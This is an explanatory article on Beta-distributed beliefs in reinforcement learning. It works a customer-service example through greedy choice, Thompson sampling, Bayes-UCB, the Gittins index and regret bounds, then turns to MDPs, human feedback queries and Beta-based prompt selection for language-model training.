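# Beta-distributed beliefs in reinforcement learning, and when a system should ask people for feedback

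## Beta distributions, bandits and the trade-off between exploring and exploiting

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning from rewards how to make a series of decisions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length survey, describes the usual set-up, in which an agent (the system that decides) observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. The agent's goal is to maximize the expected sum of rewards. Because nobody tells the agent which action was right, each decision both earns a reward and produces data for later decisions, and these two purposes can conflict. The agent can exploit, taking the action that looks best on present evidence, or explore, taking another action to learn from its result.

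To balance exploring and exploiting, a system needs to track what it has learned and how certain that knowledge is. When the unknown is a rate, such as how often a method works, a Beta distribution can represent both.

### Bandit problems, regret and MDPs

For example, a software assistant might answer each customer request in one of two ways. Method A replies from a stored list of answers, and method B searches the company's records first. A reply that solves the customer's problem is a success, worth 1, and one that does not is a failure, worth 0. A succeeds 60 percent of the time and B 80 percent, but the assistant starts without these figures.

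This is a bandit problem, in which a system repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it doesn't know and can learn only by trying them. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine, and much of the literature calls the options "arms". *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) describes the problem as T rounds, in each of which the learner picks one option and sees only that option's reward. If the assistant uses A and fails, its data don't show whether B would have worked. The horizon is the number of decisions left, which is T at the start.

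Regret measures how well the assistant does. It is the reward lost compared with always taking the best option:

Regret(T) = T × (best success rate) − (sum of the success rates of the methods chosen)

If the assistant sends 100 of 1,000 requests to A and the rest to B, its regret is 100 × 0.2 = 20 successes. A reasonable learner makes fewer mistakes over time, so its regret per decision shrinks towards zero as T grows. If regret keeps growing in proportion to T, the learner is still choosing the worse option in a roughly constant share of its decisions.

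In a bandit problem, the assistant's choice does not affect later requests. In a Markov decision process (MDP), each action brings a reward and can also change the system's state. The assistant would face an MDP if a failed reply made the customer angry and angry customers were harder to satisfy. A bandit is an MDP whose state never changes. The assistant's belief does change, though, and *Reinforcement Learning* shows that we can treat that belief as the state. A trial of B then moves the assistant from one belief to another, and we can ask what that move is worth.

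### The Beta distribution and its update

Write θ for the unknown success rate of one method. The assistant's belief about θ is a distribution over the values between 0 and 1 that θ might have. Under Beta(a, b), where a and b are positive numbers, the density at θ is proportional to

θᵃ⁻¹ (1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹

Beta(1, 1) is flat, so every rate is equally plausible. Raising a shifts the curve towards 1, and raising b shifts it towards 0.

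Bayes' rule turns this belief into the posterior, the belief updated on the evidence so far. It multiplies the density at each θ by the probability of the observed result given that θ, then rescales so that the total probability is 1. A success has probability θ, so the product is θᵃ (1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹, the shape of Beta(a+1, b). A failure has probability 1 − θ, so the product is θᵃ⁻¹ (1 − θ)ᵇ, the shape of Beta(a, b+1). After s successes and f failures, in any order, the belief is Beta(a+s, b+f).

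Two running counts therefore hold the whole belief. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, call a and b pseudo-counts, because a prior of Beta(2, 2) acts much like a few trials that the assistant has already seen. (The general formula in *Reinforcement Learning* has the two counts swapped. Successes go with a.)

The mean and variance are

mean = a / (a+b)

variance = ab / [(a+b)² (a+b+1)]

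If the mean stays fixed, the variance falls as a+b grows. For example, 18 more successes and 18 more failures would turn a Beta(2, 2) belief into Beta(20, 20), which has the same mean but a smaller variance.

| | Beta(2, 2) | Beta(20, 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance | 0.05 | 0.0061 |
| Standard deviation | 0.22 | 0.078 |
| Chance that the rate is above 0.7 | 22% | 0.4% |
| Mean after one more success | 0.60 | 0.51 |

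An assistant that stored only the estimate 0.5 would treat the two cases alike. In the first case, the method has about a one in five chance of being quite good, and a single result moves the estimate by 0.1. In the second case, little uncertainty remains about how good the method is.

Adding 1 to a count is the correct update only if the outcome is yes or no. For graded rewards, the lecture notes *Bayesian Bandits* (Poupart, 2017) add a sampling step. In the standard version of this step, a reward of 0.7 counts as a success with probability 0.7 and as a failure otherwise.

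The rate must also stay fixed. Suppose the belief about B is Beta(80, 20) when a change to the company's records cuts B's true rate to 0.4. The mean then takes about 100 more requests to fall even to 0.6, while the growing total a+b makes the estimate look more certain.

Finally, the trials must be independent given the rate. Ten requests from one customer about one broken invoice may all succeed or all fail. They add ten to the count but carry little more information than one request, so the belief becomes narrower than the evidence warrants.

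### How greedy choice fails

The obvious policy, called greedy choice, is to use whichever method has the higher mean, but early bad luck can lead it to settle on the worse method.

Suppose both methods start at Beta(1, 1) and the assistant uses B for the first request. B fails one time in five. If it fails here, its belief becomes Beta(1, 2), with mean 1/3, while A's mean is still 1/2, so the next request goes to A. Assuming the assistant doesn't switch on a tie, it will try B again only if A's mean drops below 1/3, which requires A's failures to exceed twice its successes by at least two. Since A works 60 percent of the time, the chance that this ever happens is about 21 percent. In the other 79 percent of cases, the assistant stays with A for good and loses 0.2 successes per request, or about 200 over 1,000 requests. Further results from A don't correct the mistake, because A's true success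 rate is higher than the assistant's estimate of 1/3 for B.

The assistant can neglect B even when B has had no bad luck. If the first request goes to A instead, the assistant never tries B in one run out of three. Russo and colleagues found the same problem in ten thousand simulations of three options with true success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, where the average regret per choice did not fall to zero. If the worst option comes first and succeeds twice, its mean is 0.75 while the untried options remain at 0.5. Further use brings that mean down towards 0.7, which is still above 0.5, so the other options stay untried.

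One could suspect these examples of being rigged. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives a theorem that holds for any prior over two options: greedy choice on Bayesian beliefs never tries the option with the lower prior mean, with probability at least equal to the gap between the two prior means. If the assistant starts A at Beta(3, 1), mean 0.75, and B at Beta(1, 1), mean 0.5, then at least a quarter of the time it will never use B. (The probability here also averages over the true rates, drawn from the prior.)

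Averaged over the results that may come in, a posterior mean equals the mean before those results, so A's average lead over B must stay at its starting value of 0.25. When greedy choice first switches to B, A's lead is zero or negative, so the runs that never switch must bring the average up to 0.25. Since a lead cannot exceed 1, the probability of never switching to B is at least 0.25.

A longer trial period at the start helps less than the textbook failure suggests. That failure happens only if every initial trial of the better option fails, and for method B the chance of ten failures in a row is about one in ten million. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves a far larger lower bound on the chance of failure. When the two success rates are close, the chance that greedy choice picks the worse option in every later round is at least of the order of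 1/√N, where N is the number of initial trials of each option, so four times as many trials only halve the bound. The results extend to greedy choice on independent Beta beliefs, which is the assistant's case.

Greedy choice does work well in some problems, and *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) identifies which ones when the set of possible reward functions is finite. It fails when there is a "decoy", an alternative reward function that agrees with the truth about some inferior option but makes that option the best. Greedy choice then has a positive chance of staying on the inferior option forever. For the assistant, "A works 60 percent of the time and B 50 percent" is a decoy, since results from A alone can never rule it out. If the assistant knew that the two rates add up to 1.4, learning that A's rate is 0.6 would reveal that B's is 0.8, and there would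 be no decoy. Greedy choice does well in such a problem, but so does almost any sensible method.

Greedy choice can also succeed with a very large number of options, because according to *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) it then explores as a side effect. It does not get this benefit with two options, and the same paper puts the chance of missing the better one at 0.01 or more even when the true rates are 0.9 and 0.1.

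A system with a few unrelated options has to explore on purpose. The crudest method, epsilon-greedy choice, picks a random option in a small share of rounds, so it keeps testing options that the evidence has almost ruled out. Thompson sampling draws one value from each option's posterior and picks the option with the highest draw, so its choices take into account how wide each belief is.

### Success rates, trust and preferences

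A Beta distribution can describe any quantity between 0 and 1, not only a success rate. Research on people and machines uses it for at least three such quantities, which are easy to confuse because the notation is the same.

An option's success rate is a fact about the option: how often method B solves the problem.

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) distinguishes a person's trust in a robot from the robot's reliability, which is the probability that it succeeds at a task. Both lie between 0 and 1, but they can differ widely. For example, a customer who has just seen two failures may put little trust in a method that works 80 percent of the time. Trust also changes with experience, which violates the fixed-rate condition, so the Beta model of trust needs its own update rule.

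The chance that a person prefers one option to another depends on the person and both options. Even if A and B both succeeded 80 percent of the time, a customer might choose A's replies nine times in ten because they are shorter. Each comparison has a yes-or-no result, so the simple update applies if the customer's tastes don't change and the comparisons are independent. Starting from a uniform prior, seven choices of A in ten comparisons give Beta(8, 4). Its mean of 0.67 estimates the chance that the customer prefers A to B, not A's success rate.

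The system also gets evidence about the three quantities in different ways. In the bandit problem, it observes the outcome of the method it chose without having to ask anyone. To get evidence about trust and preferences, it usually has to send a person a request, called a query, which takes some of that person's time.

A trust report is a person's rating, on a bounded scale, of how much they trust the system at that moment. In *TIP* (2023), a model of trust in teams of people and robots, the scale runs from 0 (no trust) to 1 (complete trust). Participants in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022) rated a drone during the task on a 100-point slider. One rating takes little effort, but people in the experiment whose data Guo and Yang used had to give 300 in about an hour. They flew four simulated drones and searched images for threats, and after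 each of 100 trials they rated the drones' reliability, their own trust and their confidence. Guo and Yang point out that people under a heavy workload or time pressure may not have time to report at regular intervals. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) instead uses a single slider that people move whenever they choose. This avoids interrupting them, but the system no longer controls when it gets a report.

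In a preference report, a person states which of two options they prefer. To get one, the assistant has to run both methods on the same request, and the customer has to read two replies instead of one. The assistant receives only a choice between A and B, which does not show whether either reply solved the problem.

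## Choosing actions from Beta beliefs

The assistant sees every outcome without any penalty, so trying a method to learn about it means giving up only the reward that the other method would have brought. Thompson sampling uses the Beta beliefs to set how often the assistant gives up that reward to learn. William Thompson proposed it in 1933 for dividing patients between two medical treatments. It drew little attention until experiments around 2010 showed how well it performed.

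### Thompson sampling step by step

For each request, the assistant does the following:

1. It draws one number at random from its belief about A and one from its belief about B.
2. It uses the method with the higher number.
3. It updates that method's counts with the result. The other method's belief stays as it was.

Suppose both methods started at Beta(1, 1). A has since had six successes and two failures, which gives Beta(7, 3), and B has had one of each, which gives Beta(2, 2). The means are 0.7 and 0.5, so greedy choice would use A. Under Thompson sampling B still has a chance, and we can work it out exactly. A draw from Beta(2, 2) exceeds a given number x with probability 1 − 3x² + 2x³. If x is itself a draw from Beta(7, 3), the average of x² is 28/55 and the average of x³ is 21/55, so

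P(B's draw is higher) = 1 − 3 × 28/55 + 2 × 21/55 = 13/55 ≈ 0.24

The next request therefore has about a one in four chance of going to B. This is also the probability, given the evidence so far, that B's true success rate is higher than A's, which is why *Reinforcement Learning* gives "probability matching" as another name for the method.

The share changes as evidence on B comes in. The table keeps A at Beta(7, 3) throughout.

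| New results for B | Belief about B | Chance that B gets the next request |
|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(2, 2) | 24% |
| 1 success | Beta(3, 2) | 35% |
| 1 failure | Beta(2, 3) | 12% |
| 2 failures | Beta(2, 4) | 6% |
| 8 successes, 2 failures | Beta(10, 4) | 52% |
| 18 successes, 18 failures | Beta(20, 20) | 11% |
| 80 successes, 20 failures | Beta(82, 22) | 70% |

Beta(2, 2) and Beta(20, 20) have the same mean, but B's share falls from 24 to 11 percent because the narrower belief makes B less likely to be the better method. In the last row, A still gets 30 percent of requests despite B's excellent record, because the belief about A rests on only eight results and A could still be better. Those requests narrow the belief about A and, since A's true rate is 0.6, tend to lower its mean.

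Unlike greedy choice, Thompson sampling can't abandon B for good after a single early failure. That failure leaves the belief about B at Beta(1, 2). Even if the assistant knew A's rate to be exactly 0.6, a draw from B's belief would exceed it with probability 0.4² = 0.16. B's belief doesn't change while B goes unused, so this probability stays the same for each request, and B gets another trial after about six requests on average.

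The number in step 1 is a possible success rate, not a possible outcome, and Russo and colleagues warn against confusing the two. Suppose an assistant knew the true rates, 0.6 for A and 0.8 for the other method, but chose by simulating one success or failure for each and tossing a coin on ties. It would send 40 percent of requests to A forever. Drawing a success rate from the belief does better because the belief narrows as results come in.

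### The comparison with greedy choice

Russo and colleagues also tested Thompson sampling in the simulations where greedy choice got stuck, in which the options had success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. By the 1,000th choice, Thompson sampling picked the best option in the vast majority of runs, and its average regret per choice shrank towards zero.

One set of rates could favor either method, so a second test drew new rates uniformly between 0 and 1 for each run. The pattern was the same, but regret was higher early on and lower later than in the first test. Random rates usually lie further apart, so a wrong choice loses more reward, but the best action is easier to identify.

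In another of their examples, one option has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 trials, a second 400 times in 1,000, and a third twice in five. The second and third have about the same average, but only the third could plausibly be better than the first. Thompson sampling picks the three options with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. Epsilon-greedy choice, which explores at random, would try the second option as often as the third.

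### Other rules that use the same belief

Bayes-UCB replaces the random draw with an upper quantile of each belief and picks the option whose quantile is highest. The true rate probably does not exceed this quantile. Kaufmann (2016), in *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, sets the quantile level after t choices at 1 − 1/t, apart from a logarithmic factor. After the ten results above, the level is 0.9. The quantiles are 0.87 for A and 0.80 for B, so A gets the request. If A then handles ten more requests and keeps its mean of 0.7, its belief narrows to Beta(14, 6) while the level rises to 0.95. B's quantile is now 0.86 and A's is 0.85, so B gets the next request. An option that isn't chosen is eventually tried again, because its belief stays the same while the rising level increases its quantile.

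Upper bounds work less well when one action combines many uncertain rates. Russo and colleagues simulated a system that showed users lists of 100 items chosen from 1,000 and had to learn how attractive each item was. A standard upper-bound rule had a total regret of about 1,223, against 72 for Thompson sampling. The rule scored each list as if all 100 items were as attractive as the evidence allowed, but items are almost never all that attractive at once. Tuning the rule's bonus for the task cut its regret to 115. On lists of 10 items chosen from 50, a tuned version beat Thompson sampling, with a regret of 160 against 183.

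The Gittins index takes more future uses into account. Suppose the assistant must pay a fixed price each time it uses a method and may stop at any time. The index is the highest price at which starting is worthwhile. If only one use remains, B's index is its mean, 0.5. With two uses, the assistant can pay for one trial and continue only if it succeeds, which raises the index to 0.533. With three uses, it is 0.556. A's index rises only from 0.7 with one use to 0.711 with two, because another result would change the assistant's estimate of A less than its estimate of B.

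Gittins proved in 1979 that always picking the option with the highest index is exactly optimal if the options are independent and each later reward counts for a fixed fraction less than the one before. Calculating the index for each option separately takes far less computation than planning over all of them together. Kaufmann notes that no rule of this kind is exactly optimal without the discount. But in her simulations of two options over up to 70 choices, a version of the index for a fixed horizon had almost the same average regret as the exact optimum.

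Exact planning finds that optimum by working backwards from the last decision. Let V(r) be the highest expected number of successes from r remaining requests, given the current counts, and let m be the mean of a method's belief. Then V(0) = 0 and

V(r) = the larger, over the two methods, of m × [1 + V(r−1) after a success] + (1−m) × V(r−1) after a failure

Bellman used this kind of recursion in 1956 for a problem in which one option's rate was already known, according to *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a history of the subject. Exact planning is difficult because there are so many cases to compute. Two methods have four counts between them, which can take about 1.2 million combinations over 70 requests and 42 billion over 1,000. With a third method, there are 1.4 quadrillion combinations over 1,000 requests. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal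 Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) treats exact planning for three treatments as infeasible at horizons of 100 or more.

### What Thompson sampling optimises

Thompson sampling did not come from a stated objective, but Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, found one that it implicitly follows. In the case of A at Beta(7, 3) and B at Beta(2, 2), let x be the expected reward from the next request. Always using A gives x = 0.70. An assistant that knew which method was better would expect 0.735. Thompson sampling, with its 24 percent share for B, expects 0.653, and this is exactly the x that minimises

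(0.735 − x)² + 0.164 x

The squared term pushes x up, towards the method with the higher mean, while the second term pushes it down, towards more exploration. The second term's coefficient, 0.164, is the covariance between A's lead over B and a variable that is +1 if A is better and −1 if B is. The coefficient shrinks to zero as the assistant becomes sure which method is better.

Qu and colleagues prove that if we multiply the coefficient by any constant other than 1, then from some starting belief the rule commits fully to one option while the other may still be better.

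One weakness they identify is that the coefficient measures how uncertain the assistant is, not whether trying the less promising method would reduce that uncertainty. Suppose the assistant knows that one method works exactly half the time, while its belief about the other is Beta(3, 2), with mean 0.6. It has no reason to use the known method, because the other has a higher expected success rate and is the only one left to learn about. Thompson sampling still uses the known method 31 percent of the time. A policy that minimises the total of squared regret would never use it here, and in simulations with normally distributed rewards, Qu and colleagues found that this policy had substantially lower regret than Thompson sampling. Computing the policy usually requires solving a planning problem over beliefs, which Thompson sampling avoids.

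### Regret guarantees

The usual yardstick is a lower bound that Lai and Robbins proved in 1985. It applies to any rule that does reasonably well whatever the true rates are. As the number of requests T grows, such a rule must use an option with rate p, when the best has rate q, at least about ln(T) / K(p, q) times, where

K(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln[(1−p)/(1−q)]

K(p, q) measures how easily one can tell from results that the rate is p and not q. For the assistant's true rates, K(0.6, 0.8) is 0.105. Over 1,000 requests, the bound is about 66 uses of A, or a regret of about 13 successes. Greedy choice loses roughly 200 successes when it settles on A. The bound holds only as the number of requests grows to infinity, and a good rule can fall below it over a finite number.

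Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012) proved in *Thompson Sampling* that the method reaches this bound for yes-or-no rewards when each belief starts flat. The hardest part of the proof is showing that the best option never goes unused for long. This holds because an unused option keeps its chance of a high draw, as B did at Beta(1, 2). Kaufmann later proved the same guarantee for a slight variant of Bayes-UCB, with any starting belief that doesn't rule out any rate. The variant requires known limits on the rates, strictly between 0 and 1.

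These logarithmic guarantees are not very informative when two options are nearly equal. For rates of 0.60 and 0.61 and 1,000 requests, the formula gives about 33,000 uses of the worse option, which is more than the number of requests. Qu and colleagues show that Thompson sampling has a different guarantee that covers such cases. Its Bayes regret, which is regret averaged over true rates drawn from the starting belief, grows no faster than the square root of T. *Finite-Time Logarithmic Bayes Regret Upper Bounds* (2023) bounds the Bayes regret of a Bayesian upper-bound rule for any number of rounds, not just in the limit.

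The Gittins index has no such guarantee. With probability one it eventually settles on a single option, and there is a positive chance that this option is the wrong one, which makes regret grow in proportion to T. The index still maximizes its own objective, expected discounted reward. If each reward counts for 1 percent less than the one before, all future rewards together are worth at most about 100 present ones, so the assistant should give up only a limited amount of reward to find the better method.

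| Rule | What it optimises | Work for each choice | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | Implicitly, squared regret plus an uncertainty term | One random draw per option | Reaches the Lai–Robbins bound; Bayes regret at most of order √T |
| Bayes-UCB | No explicit objective; acts on an optimistic estimate | One quantile per option | Reaches the Lai–Robbins bound |
| Gittins index | Discounted reward, exactly | A stopping problem per option | Optimal with discounting; regret can grow in proportion to T |
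| Exact planning | Total reward over the horizon, exactly | A table of all possible counts, computed in advance | Lowest possible Bayes regret, of order (ln T)² |

In practice the differences in regret are often small. Kaufmann ran 10,000 simulations of 1,000 choices each between two options and found that Thompson sampling and Bayes-UCB had similar regret. The fixed-horizon Gittins index had clearly lower regret when the success rates were low (0.05 and 0.15). Over 10,000 choices, Kaufmann and colleagues found that Thompson sampling did somewhat better than Bayes-UCB. The main advantage of Thompson sampling is that drawing a random sample takes less computation than calculating a quantile, and much less than planning ahead.

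### Long tasks and Markov decision processes

In an MDP, the assistant must learn both how often its actions succeed and how they change the state. Suppose that after each message a customer is calm, annoyed or gone. A Beta belief covers only two outcomes, so the assistant needs a Dirichlet distribution, which has one count for each possible next state. Under Dirichlet(6, 3, 1), the expected probabilities of calm, annoyed and gone are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and each observed change adds 1 to the matching count. With two possible next states, the Dirichlet distribution is a Beta distribution.

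Thompson sampling extends to MDPs, where it is called posterior sampling. At the start of a conversation, the assistant draws a success rate for each action in each state from its Beta beliefs and a set of transition probabilities from its Dirichlet beliefs. These draws define one MDP that fits the evidence. The assistant finds the best policy for that MDP, follows it to the end of the conversation and then updates its counts.

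Making a fresh draw at every step can work much worse than drawing once per episode, even though it lets each action use the latest evidence. In an example from Russo and colleagues, an agent starts in the middle of a row of states, N steps from either end. One of the two ends holds a reward, with equal probability, and an episode is just long enough to reach an end. An agent that draws once per episode might draw "the reward is on the right" and walk right for N steps. It then knows which end holds the reward, even if the draw was wrong.

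An agent that draws from its beliefs at every step may head right after one draw and left after the next. Because it learns nothing on the way, each step is effectively a coin toss, and the agent reaches the rewarding end only if all N steps go toward it. This takes 2^N episodes on average, or about a million when N is 20. The lack of learning along the way makes this case extreme. When the agent also had to learn the rewards and transitions in every state, drawing at every step did less badly but still worse than drawing once per episode, and the gap grew with the length of the row. Drawing once per episode also takes less computation, since the agent solves one MDP per episode instead of one per step.

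Holding a draw for a whole episode makes exploration consistent, but the agent still doesn't plan what to learn. It can do so in a Bayes-adaptive MDP, whose state Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, define as the state of the environment together with the agent's current belief. An action can change both. For example, it may annoy the customer and also update the belief from Beta(2, 2) to Beta(3, 2). A policy that maximises expected reward in this larger problem explores exactly as much as is worthwhile, because an action's value includes the reward from better decisions that its result makes possible later. Exact planning for a bandit problem is the special case in which only the belief changes.

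The larger problem usually has far too many states to solve exactly. BAMCP, an algorithm that Schulze and Evans build on, approximates the solution by simulation. Before each action, it repeatedly draws an MDP from the belief, simulates a possible future in it and stores the average return of each action in a tree of possible histories. It runs more simulations of actions that have done well or that it has rarely tried. As the number of simulations grows, its choices converge to the optimal ones, but it needs a large amount of computation before every action.

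### Where Thompson sampling does badly

Thompson sampling does not account for how many requests remain. With A at Beta(7, 3) and B at Beta(2, 2), it has a 24 percent chance of choosing B for the last request, when the assistant can no longer use what it learns. Trying B instead of A loses 0.2 successes on average. Even knowing for certain which method is better would raise the expected success rate only from 0.70 to 0.735, a gain of 0.035 for each later request. With fewer than six requests to follow, the total gain can't make up for the loss, so exact planning would never try B.

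The problem grows with the number of options. Russo and colleagues describe a gambler playing a slot machine with several arms while he waits for friends. If he expects to make fewer plays than there are arms, he does better to stay with the best of the first few arms than to keep trying new ones. They mention a variant, satisficing Thompson sampling, that looks for an option close enough to the best. A similar problem arises when success rates change quickly, because what the system learns soon goes out of date.

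Thompson sampling can also miss the most informative action. Suppose that exactly one of 100 fixes solves a recurring fault, and that a diagnostic test would identify it but does not fix anything itself. One of the fixes is best in every draw from the belief, so Thompson sampling never runs the test. It tries the fixes one by one and fails 49.5 times on average before finding the right one. Running the test first would give up at most one success. Russo and colleagues use an example of this form and suggest information-directed sampling as a remedy. That method picks actions by weighing their squared expected regret against the information they provide. Asking a person a question is often like running the test, in that it provides information without solving the problem, but it also takes the person's time.

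With very many options, Thompson sampling keeps trying new ones for too long. Suppose the assistant has found a method that works 95 percent of the time and has 100 untried methods at Beta(1, 1). It will use the good method only if all 100 other draws fall below 0.95, and the probability of that is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 percent. Almost every request goes to an untried method, which works half the time on average and could improve on the known one by at most 5 percentage points.

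*Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) compares Thompson sampling with greedy choice and with annealed softmax, which increasingly favours options with higher observed success rates but ignores how wide the beliefs are. The true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 20 options and 50,000 choices, total regret was 102 for Thompson sampling, 604 for annealed softmax and 1,056 for greedy choice. With 400 options and 5,000 choices, Thompson sampling had slightly higher regret than annealed softmax (444 against 398), and greedy choice did about as well as annealed softmax.

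Ignoring uncertainty does little harm in the second case because many of the 400 options are nearly as good as the best, so a rule that settles on the wrong one has probably still found a good one. For m options and T choices, Overman and Bayati prove that the Bayes regret of annealed softmax is at most of order m + T/m, up to logarithmic factors, provided that good options are common enough. That bound is lowest when m is near the square root of T, which is about 71 options for 5,000 choices. The advantage disappears when good options are rare. In simulations with 50 options, the regret of greedy choice rose from 43 when good options were plentiful to 389 when they were scarce.

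They also tried greedy choice on the Beta means, with a separate starting belief for each option. This skips the initial trial of every option that their other greedy rules need. With 400 options and 5,000 choices, its regret was 9.8, while every method that did not choose by the Beta means had regret above 150. But in that test each option's starting mean was set almost exactly to its true rate, so the rule favored the best options from the beginning.

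A fairer test added random errors to the starting means, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Over 50,000 choices among 2,000 options, greedy choice on the means had a regret of 177, against 1,166 for Thompson sampling with the same starting beliefs. With 20 options, Thompson sampling did better, with a regret of 123 against 588 for the softmax version of the rule. A rough idea of which options are good can replace exploration when there are thousands of them, because some of the highly ranked options really are good. With only 20, the system still has to find out which of its starting beliefs are wrong.

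## Beta beliefs in the training of language models

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. The program gives the model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Choosing which problems to train on is a bandit problem with thousands of options, and several recent methods use a Beta belief about the unknown probability that the model solves each training problem. This probability changes as the model learns.

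### Why some prompts teach nothing

A prompt is the text that the model has to answer, in this case one problem. Under GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used training algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, often eight. The algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

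Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from comparing the answers, although generating all eight took computation.

For a prompt that the model solves with probability p, the chance of a mixed group, with both right and wrong answers, is

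U(p) = 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

When each answer has probability p of being right, a group of eight has a 99 percent chance of containing both right and wrong answers at p = 0.5, but only a 34 percent chance at p = 0.05 or 0.95. *ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) proves that the squared advantages add up to the same total in every such mixed group, whether one answer was right or four. By this measure, a prompt's difficulty changes how often it gives a signal but not the signal's strength.

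Dynamic sampling finds useful prompts by running more of them than it needs. It discards groups of answers with identical rewards and continues until it has a full batch of groups with mixed rewards. This works well, but generating the discarded answers can take up most of the computation.

### MoPPS

A Beta belief can predict which prompts will give mixed groups before the model answers them. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty Be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, introduced a method of this kind called MoPPS (Model Predictive Prompt Selection). Every prompt starts at Beta(1, 1), and each training step works as follows:

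1. MoPPS takes a random set of candidate prompts from the pool.
2. It draws one possible success rate for each candidate from that prompt's belief.
3. It selects the prompts whose draws are closest to a target of 0.5.
4. The model writes eight answers to each selected prompt and trains on them.
5. MoPPS updates the beliefs about the selected prompts.

MoPPS makes the same draw as Thompson sampling, but uses it to find prompts that the model solves about half the time, rather than the option with the highest success rate, as the customer-service assistant did. For an untried prompt, the draw has a 10 percent chance of landing within 0.05 of the 0.5 target. If the model solves the prompt in four of eight attempts, the belief becomes Beta(5, 5) and the chance rises to 24 percent. If it succeeds in all eight, the belief becomes Beta(9, 1) and the chance falls to 0.4 percent.

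*BOTS* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method and points out that selecting by the mean instead can miss a prompt of ideal difficulty when the estimate of its difficulty is uncertain.

MoPPS runs the same number of prompts at every step, so it uses its beliefs to choose which prompts to run, but not to decide whether another result is worth obtaining.

Qu, Wang and colleagues compared MoPPS with random selection and dynamic sampling on three kinds of task. In Countdown, the model has to reach a target by combining given numbers, such as making 98 from 44, 19 and 35. The table gives test accuracy, with the number of answers generated during training in brackets. Model sizes are in billions of parameters (B), and the MATH row averages five mathematics benchmarks.

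| Training task | Random selection | Dynamic sampling | MoPPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 3B | 69.9% (246,000) | 75.0% (1,141,000) | 74.5% (246,000) |
| Countdown, 7B | 77.8% (246,000) | 81.3% (1,006,000) | 82.2% (246,000) |
| Geometry, 3B | 40.7% (492,000) | 44.3% (1,262,000) | 45.2% (492,000) |
| MATH, 1.5B | 48.6% (737,000) | 52.0% (2,933,000) | 51.8% (737,000) |

On Countdown, MoPPS trained about 1.8 times as fast as random selection. With the 3B model, it came within half a point of dynamic sampling while generating just over 21 percent as many answers. Targets of 0.3 and 0.7 both gave worse results than 0.5, because MoPPS then selected more prompts that the model always failed or always solved.

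A later paper, *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (Wen, Tao and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller benefit from MoPPS. The team trained a 4B model on Countdown, where MoPPS averaged 63.4 percent and random selection averaged 62.5 percent. Their own method, which also learns from results on other prompts, reached 65.4 percent. Some of the team also built MoPPS, so bias against it is an unlikely explanation for the smaller benefit.

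The number of problems may explain much of the difference. The original Countdown experiment had 2,000 problems and generated about 31,000 groups of answers, or about 15 per problem. Wen and colleagues used 20,000 problems, so the same number of groups would average only about 1.5 per problem. Most beliefs would then rest on one or two groups, and a separate belief for each prompt can't use the model's results on similar prompts.

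### Discounting old evidence

The ordinary Beta update assumes a fixed success rate, and training is meant to change it. MoPPS therefore shrinks the old counts towards their starting values before it adds new results. If the model gets s answers right and f wrong, the update is

a ← λa + (1 − λ) + s

b ← λb + (1 − λ) + f

where λ is the share of old evidence to keep. With λ = 1, this is the ordinary update.

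Suppose the model gets two of eight answers to a prompt right, and later six of eight. The belief after the first group is Beta(3, 7). Without discounting, the second group gives Beta(9, 9), with mean 0.5. With λ = 0.5 it gives Beta(8, 6), with mean 0.57, which is closer to the latest result. Discounting also limits how certain the belief can become. With eight answers per group and λ = 0.5, a+b never exceeds 18, however often the prompt comes up.

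The choice of λ trades bias against variance. Old results describe an earlier version of the model, so keeping them biases the estimate towards an outdated rate. Discarding them leaves only a few answers to estimate from, so the estimate varies more by chance. Qu, Wang and colleagues saw both problems on Countdown, where λ = 0.5 did better than keeping everything or keeping only the latest group. On MATH, where success rates changed more slowly, they did not discount old results.

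They also prove a bound on the error of the belief's mean, but it is too loose to support the method. If we apply the bound repeatedly with any λ below 1, it settles above 0.5, but always guessing 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.5. The better evidence is that, across their tasks, the measured rank correlation between predicted and observed success rates rose above 0.5 and stayed there.

MoPPS discounts the belief about a prompt only when it selects that prompt. In *Taming Non-stationary Bandits*, Raj and Kalyani (2017) explain that this suits options whose rates change only when the system uses them. If rates also change at other times, the system can miss an improvement in an option it has stopped using. To address this, they discount every belief at every step. The mean of an unused option then stays almost the same while its variance grows, so Thompson sampling eventually tries it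 again.

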